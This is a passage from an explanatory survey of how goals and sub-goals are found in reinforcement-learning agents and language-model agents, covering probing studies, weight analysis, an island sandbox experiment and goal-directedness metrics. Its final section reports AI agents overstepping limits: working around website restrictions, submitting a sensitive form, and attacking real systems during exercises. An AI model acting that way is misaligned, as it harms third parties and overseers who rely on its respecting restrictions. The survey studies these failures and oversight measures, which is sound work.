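Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of another network of the same design and found 59 that directly represent planned paths. A high value at a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that the agent will push a box right from there. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

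They then compared edits to these channels with edits based on probes, counting how often each made the agent take a chosen alternative move. For box movements, the channel edits succeeded 86.3% of the time and the probe-based edits 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict well but still be unreliable for choosing which channels to edit.

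Because the researchers knew where the plan is stored, they could also work out from the weights how the network builds it. Small grids of weights, applied at every square, lengthen a path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. Where two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. After the researchers multiplied the path-lengthening weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

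On this account, the agent learned something slightly different from what its training rewarded. The reward falls by 0.1 with every step, but the values in the path channels don't depend on a path's length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because its two ends meet sooner, and the first complete path suppresses the rest. The researchers exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. Someone who had watched it only on ordinary levels would have concluded that it prefers short paths and wrongly predicted its choice here.

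The Sokoban agent shows that ordinary training can produce a network that plans. It is less clear whether the network has sub-goals as distinct items. Pushing a box out of the way to enter a corridor fits the definition of a sub-goal, since the agent does it only to reach something else. But the network stores directions for individual squares, and the researchers group some of them under a description such as "clear the corridor".

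### An agent with habits instead of plans

The same approach gave a very different result in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by *Minecraft* in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. *Searching for Goals*, an undated project page, describes looking for goals in an agent with about 5 million weights and a memory of past observations. The game seemed promising for this search because most achievements depend on earlier ones.

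Linear probes predicted the agent's likely sub-goals with high accuracy, but so did probes trained on the raw observation, because the player's surroundings and inventory usually make it obvious what to do next. Using the probes' weights to steer the agent towards other goals failed. The page concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals.

The probe results alone don't support a conclusion that strong. If a probe can already get the answer from the raw observation, a probe on the activations can do little better, whether or not the network represents goals. The same problem arises with the two-room agent that always starts on the left. The failure to steer is more informative, but only about goals that a linear probe could detect. Linear probes can miss what a network represents, as they largely did with the language model's map of its grid.

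The researchers had more success with the weights themselves:

1. They trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one for killing cows and nothing else. A penalty discouraged changes to the weights.
2. They identified the weights that had changed most.
3. They transplanted only those weights into the original agent and measured how well it did on the new task.

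Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy. Some of the other rewards were for tasks such as making torches and building bridges across water.

The page presents this as evidence of "goal-conditioned reflexes" without long-range reasoning towards a goal. On this view, the agent has many habits, each triggered by certain conditions, and a transplant strengthens some of them. An agent with a stronger coal-gathering habit would mine any coal it came across but wouldn't plan a route to distant coal. The researchers also didn't find a general goal setting that they could adjust to any target, since the weights they found were tied to particular tasks.

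The page describes the evidence as inconclusive. The transplants show that a small change is enough to give the agent a new priority. They don't show that the original agent stored its goals in the changed weights, because the extra training created the changes and the penalty encouraged it to keep them small. A test to distinguish habits from plans would put the target where the agent has to move away from it first, as in the corner at (−1,3). A habit of approaching visible coal would fail there, while a plan could succeed.

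### The objection that goals have no fixed form

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a network can reveal its goals. They argue that networks can implement the same goal in very different ways, so there may be no common pattern for a probe to learn. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that required telling two clusters of points apart. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. With enough networks for a reliable result, neither kind of classifier did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

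A simpler explanation for this failure is that reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does. A layer of just 10 neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders. A classifier that treats the weights as a plain list has to learn that all of these are equivalent, and 1,000 examples are far too few for that. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes the field of reading networks from their weights, where handling such symmetries is one of the main concerns.

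Methods that take the network's structure into account do much better. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) compared several methods on small networks that each store one image of a handwritten digit. A method that used only summary statistics of the weights identified the digit 39.8% of the time, compared with 92.3% for one that treated the network as a graph of connected neurons.

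*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) comes closer to the question of goals. The language model Claude had to work out from a network's weights which Atari game it had been trained on. Claude knew that the input was the console's memory and which 18 actions were available, but it had no list of candidate games and could not run the networks. It named the right game in 14 of 15 attempts for three of the four networks, and every time for copies of those three with their neurons reordered, but it was always wrong about the fourth network.

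This is a small test, and part of the success came from knowledge of the games. The weights show which bytes of memory a network responds to, but Claude had to recall which game uses those bytes. Identifying the game also does not reveal the agent's goal. Someone who worked out from the weights of Langosco and colleagues' agent that it had trained on CoinRun would still not know that it ignored the coin.

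The cheese and Sokoban studies avoid the problem of different implementations by examining one network at a time. If every network stores its target differently, researchers can still find it, but they have to repeat the search for each network. This may be less of a burden than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest, since Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels in four more networks that they had trained separately.

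Other parts of the objection are harder to answer. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to look for cheese but registers only that it is looking for something yellow. Similarly, the 11 channels that respond to cheese in these mazes might respond to any yellow object. Researchers could test this by placing other yellow objects in the maze, but only if they first think of that possibility. All three studies began with a list of things the agent might be pursuing, and this method can't find a goal that nobody thought to list.

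An agent may also get to its goal without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice in which brain cells tracked how far the animal had got through a task rather than the place it was heading for. A probe for the goal's location would find nothing in a network that worked this way, so a failed search doesn't prove that an agent has no goal. This possibility doesn't undermine the positive results, in which changing a specific representation changed the agent's destination or route in the predicted way.

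### Sub-goals as explanations

People who debug or supervise an agent need explanations of what it is doing, because a network's activations alone are of little use to them. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) proposes judging explanations by what people can do with them, not just by whether people say they are clear. For example, a person might be given an explanation and then have to predict the agent's next action, next sub-goal or overall goal.

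Next actions are easy to check, but an agent may take thousands of them in an episode, and explaining each one would give the person too much detail. The overall goal is too general to explain what the agent is doing now. Sub-goals lie in between. Gyevnar and Towers give the example of a game in which a soldier protects a villager from skeletons. "It is going over the nearest bridge" explains what the soldier does next better than "it is moving north" or "it is protecting the villager".

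Answers about an agent's sub-goals are hard to mark. The game's program records the agent's next action, and the engineers know which reward they trained it on, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective method for determining an agent's "true" sub-goal. They suggest that researchers may have to label sub-goals by hand, in a way that is reasonable and consistent with the agent's behaviour. For the walk from (−4,2) to (2,3), the label could be "reach the doorway", "reach (−1,0)" or "get into the right room". All three fit the same steps, so a person who gave one of them would be marked wrong if the researchers had chosen another.

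Where researchers can decode a plan from the network, it could be a better standard for checking people's predictions. In Sokoban, they could compare a prediction with the decoded arrows, after confirming through interventions that the agent follows them. They would still have to decide whether a sub-goal is a single push, a box's whole route or the clearing of a corridor. Researchers have found no such plan in the Craftax agent. A label such as "gathering wood to make a table" might help people predict what that agent does next, even if its network has only learned to cut down nearby trees.

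## Language-model agents that set goals for themselves

When the agent is a language model, its goal can be a sentence. An engineer can tell it to reach (2,3) without using a particular doorway, which a single pair of coordinates can't express. The agent can write "first get to the doorway" before it moves, and later replace that plan. The same network writes the sub-goal and picks the moves, so nobody has to train a separate high-level policy. People can also read the sub-goal, unlike the directions that the manager in FeUdal Networks gives its worker.

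Observers can compare the goal an agent writes down with what it then does. But writing the goal is itself behaviour, and the agent might act the same way without it. One way to test this is to delete some of what the agent has written and see whether its actions change.

### Thirteen agents on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, connected Claude Code, a coding assistant running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island and gave it no particular task. They left 13 copies alone for 30 hours each, all with the same starting files and the same island.

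The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, the tallest of which is called the Spire. An agent receives a text list of objects and their positions and acts with six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. If the rock lands hard enough, extra cubes appear, but the researchers left the agents to discover this.

Each session began with the word "Begin". Whenever the model stopped, a program prompted it to continue "doing whatever you want to do". Every hour, the program restored the island and cleared the model's context, so only the agent's files survived, including a log of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any scripts the agent had written. The researchers introduced the resets because agents in longer sessions became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The agents' 30 hours of activity therefore depended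 partly on the resets.

The agents built towers, climbed, arranged cubes into pictures, played versions of bowling and basketball, and tested the island's physics. One spent most of an hour spelling its name in cubes. Another set out to put a cube on each of the eleven raised platforms in one session. No engineer listed the candidate goals, and no formula such as learning progress was used to choose among them. Many of the activities clearly come from the human writing that the model trained on, so the agents didn't have to invent goals from nothing, as an agent that started with only camera images would have to.

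The agents also found their own sub-goals. The Spire is too high to reach by jumping from the platform below, and agent 9 failed to reach it in its first hour. It wrote in its notes that the rock could not be placed. In the second hour it tried again from higher up and found that the rock could be placed. It carried the rock to the platform next to the Spire, stacked two cubes on it and jumped from the top. Each step was useful only for reaching the Spire, and the agent received no reward for any of them.

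### How the runs diverged

Eight of the 13 agents reached the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Five of them used the rock as a step, and three piled up cubes. Four agents built a tower at least ten blocks high. Agent 12 drew figures on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions and never stepped onto a raised platform. Each time, it checked its list of earlier figures so that it could choose a new one.

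Agent 12's notes suggest that it avoided climbing because it believed climbing wouldn't work, though an observer might conclude that it had no interest. Early on, it had measured its jump at only about 2 centimetres, marked this as verified and advised itself not to waste time on climbing. Other agents climbed by combining a jump with a move. When the researchers later asked agent 12 to get objects onto the Spire, it still stayed on the ground. A false belief can thus keep an agent from considering a whole class of goals, and here an observer could find the belief by reading a file.

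Agents sometimes revised their goals after checking their own results. In hour 22, agent 10 ran a program that reported 50 successful cycles of juggling two blocks. The run had taken 2.4 seconds, although a thrown block takes about 2.6 seconds to come back down. The agent noticed the contradiction. Its program had mostly been grabbing each block again within about 80 milliseconds of letting go. The agent cancelled its record and tried again under stricter rules.

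Cloos and colleagues cite this episode as a sign that the agent was juggling for its own sake, as in play. The behaviour could also be a habit from programming, where a good assistant checks whether a passing test has tested anything. Both explanations fit, and the researchers leave open what mechanism inside the model produces such behaviour.

### Did the instructions make the agents curious?

The agents' files described them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, which is close to Colas and colleagues' instruction to be curious. If that description caused the behaviour, the agents were following a vague order instead of setting their own goals.

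To test this, the researchers ran five more Claude agents without the file and with the system prompt cut to little more than the location of the workspace and the island's instructions. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. They also ran ten agents with the file on other models, five on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. These agents did far less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or working on their files.

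So the description was neither necessary for varied activity nor enough to produce it. The choice of model seems to matter more, though each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, and the assistant may explain part of the difference. Size or general ability may matter too. Over the first ten hours, an AI judge scored Claude Opus 4.7 about five times as high for playfulness as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

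Even the five agents without the description had some guidance. The template for their knowledge file still suggested that they mark unproven ideas as hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them, which may have encouraged the experiments. The automatic message also discouraged them from stopping. The study therefore shows what these agents do when they have to keep going and nobody else chooses their activity, which is not quite the same as what they would do if left entirely alone.

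### What the agents had learned

Cloos and colleagues then gave each of the 13 agents four goals, with an hour for each goal on a fresh copy of the island. They gave the same goals to 13 agents with empty memory files.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
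| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar overall, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar overall, and every tower was taller than 4 blocks |

Both groups used the same model weights, so any advantage must have come from the files. To find out which notes mattered, the researchers picked three experienced agents and erased every mention of one technique or belief from each agent's files. They ran the original and edited versions of each agent five times on every goal.

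Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so to build more, an agent has to know that throwing the rock produces cubes. Agent 2 built six towers on average with this knowledge and two without it, while its results on the other three goals did not change. By contrast, Agent 7 had notes that wrongly described placing blocks as an unreliable way to stack them and recommended throwing them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers erased this advice.

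The third edit removed a technique that the island's designers hadn't known about. Several agents had discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher because it keeps the agent's upward speed, a rule that an AI model had added while writing the simulator's code. Without the technique, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire in total, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

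These edits are good evidence that the skills were stored in the notes, at least for the three agents chosen. They are much easier to interpret than changes to a network's activations, since the researchers could read what they were removing. But the edits removed only techniques and beliefs. A similar test for goals would be to delete a line such as "reach the Spire next" and see whether the agent still went there.

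### Willingness and ability

When an agent states a goal and fails to reach it, it may be unable to do so or may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

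$$GD=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

Here R_actual is the agent's average result, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_able is what the agent would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent does as well as it can, even if its average result is low.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging four measurements halves the error.

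To estimate R_able, the researchers first gave the model a separate task in which it only had to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose there are five blocks, and two picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If the simulated builder averages 17.4 centimetres and the model 16.8, the model's score is (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.75.

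The other tasks involved two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model only had to name the best arrangement. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined everything, including the measuring. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

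Most of the models scored below 1 on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its tower without them, which made the tower worse. The model had stated the right sub-goal and could have reached it, so a reader who relied on that statement would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

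Ability and goal-directedness were not closely related. GPT-4o could build a requested set of towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but it did no better than the other models on the larger planning task, so its goal-directedness score was low. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement the models did less than they were capable of.

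All eight models are now old, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones. The measure still applies, but it has two weaknesses. If a model is also careless on the short tasks, the researchers will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high. And a low score doesn't show why the model held back. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal effectively.

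### What the agent believes

Agent 12 on the island was willing and able to jump, but it acted on a false belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* allows for this possibility by comparing the agent's moves with both the real map and a map decoded from its activations. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, which moved through grids one step at a time and received the whole layout as text. The grids had five sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten attempts at each grid.

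The agent made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids, but only 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. The rate was 100% on open grids and 66.6% on the most maze-like ones. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The agent therefore seems to respond to the structure of the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

Many of the agent's wrong moves fit the decoded map, but across all its moves, 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the real one. If the agent acted on the decoded map, that map should account for its moves better than the real one does. The researchers suggest that the agent's sense of position is blurred, and that they lost information by reducing it to a single cell. When they allowed several candidate cells, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real map did,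 though more candidates also give a move more chances to count as optimal.

What probes could decode from the activations changed as the model reasoned in writing. Probes identified about 75% of the cells before the reasoning and 60% after it, while their accuracy on the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Longer plans became harder to decode. A probe predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing, and less often afterwards. A researcher who probed only the end of the reasoning could miss a plan that was easier to find at the start.

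The same paper tested sub-goals with keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of attempts.

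Unlike Langosco and colleagues' key collector, GPT-OSS-20B had not trained on these grids. The researchers suspect that it had learned from text to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions did not fully override this association. If so, the wording of a task can suggest a sub-goal that the task doesn't need. To predict the agent's detours, an observer would have to know what the word "key" is usually associated with, as well as where the goal is.

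The researchers supplied the goal for both this evaluation and Everitt and colleagues' measure, so Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that the observer chooses which goals to compare still applies.

### Unwanted sub-goals in use

An agent can pursue the goal it was given by means that nobody wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude had a legitimate task and ran into a restriction on a real website or in its own tools. In most cases, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. In others, it submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but it has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site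 Limits During Internal Tests*.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than several earlier incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises that their instructions described as simulations. Anthropic assessed those incidents and found that the models never deviated from trying to solve the assigned exercise, and that in some cases they tried to stop. The models' false belief that the systems were simulated explains only part of this behaviour. When the researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still attacked.

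In these cybersecurity incidents, an observer who knew the models' goal could still have been wrong about how they would pursue it. Suppose the two rooms have a second doorway at (0,2), with a sign that forbids entry but nothing to block the way. The route from (−4,2) to (2,3) takes 7 steps through this doorway and 11 through the permitted one. An agent that assigns a penalty of less than 4 steps to disobeying the sign will ignore it, while an agent with the same goal but a penalty of more than 4 steps will take the longer route.

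Suppose someone locks the permitted doorway. The agent can go through the forbidden one or give up, so its choice also depends on how bad it is to fail. With a reward of −1 per step until arrival and no discounting, the total penalty for standing still eventually exceeds any fixed penalty for ignoring the sign. An agent trained only on that reward would go through. Language models don't necessarily weigh their options this way, but the example shows why an agent that respects a restriction when it has an alternative may break it when it has none. A test in which the permitted route is always open would not reveal the problem.

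Anthropic's cases aren't enough to determine the missing weights, because they include only unintended actions. They leave out the occasions when Claude met a restriction and stopped, so they don't show how often it ignores one. To estimate that rate, testers would have to give an agent many tasks that it can't complete by permitted means and count how often it gives up.

An engineer may not need to predict how an agent will pursue its goal if the program around the agent can check its methods. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, recommends requiring an agent to get fresh authorisation from outside whenever its task changes materially, so that its drive to finish doesn't determine what it is allowed to do. In the two-room example, the program would stop the agent at the forbidden doorway and ask the engineer, whichever route the agent had taken. This works only if the program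 can recognise the doorway. On the open web, a workaround may consist of steps that each look ordinary, so recognising when one task has become another may be the harder part.
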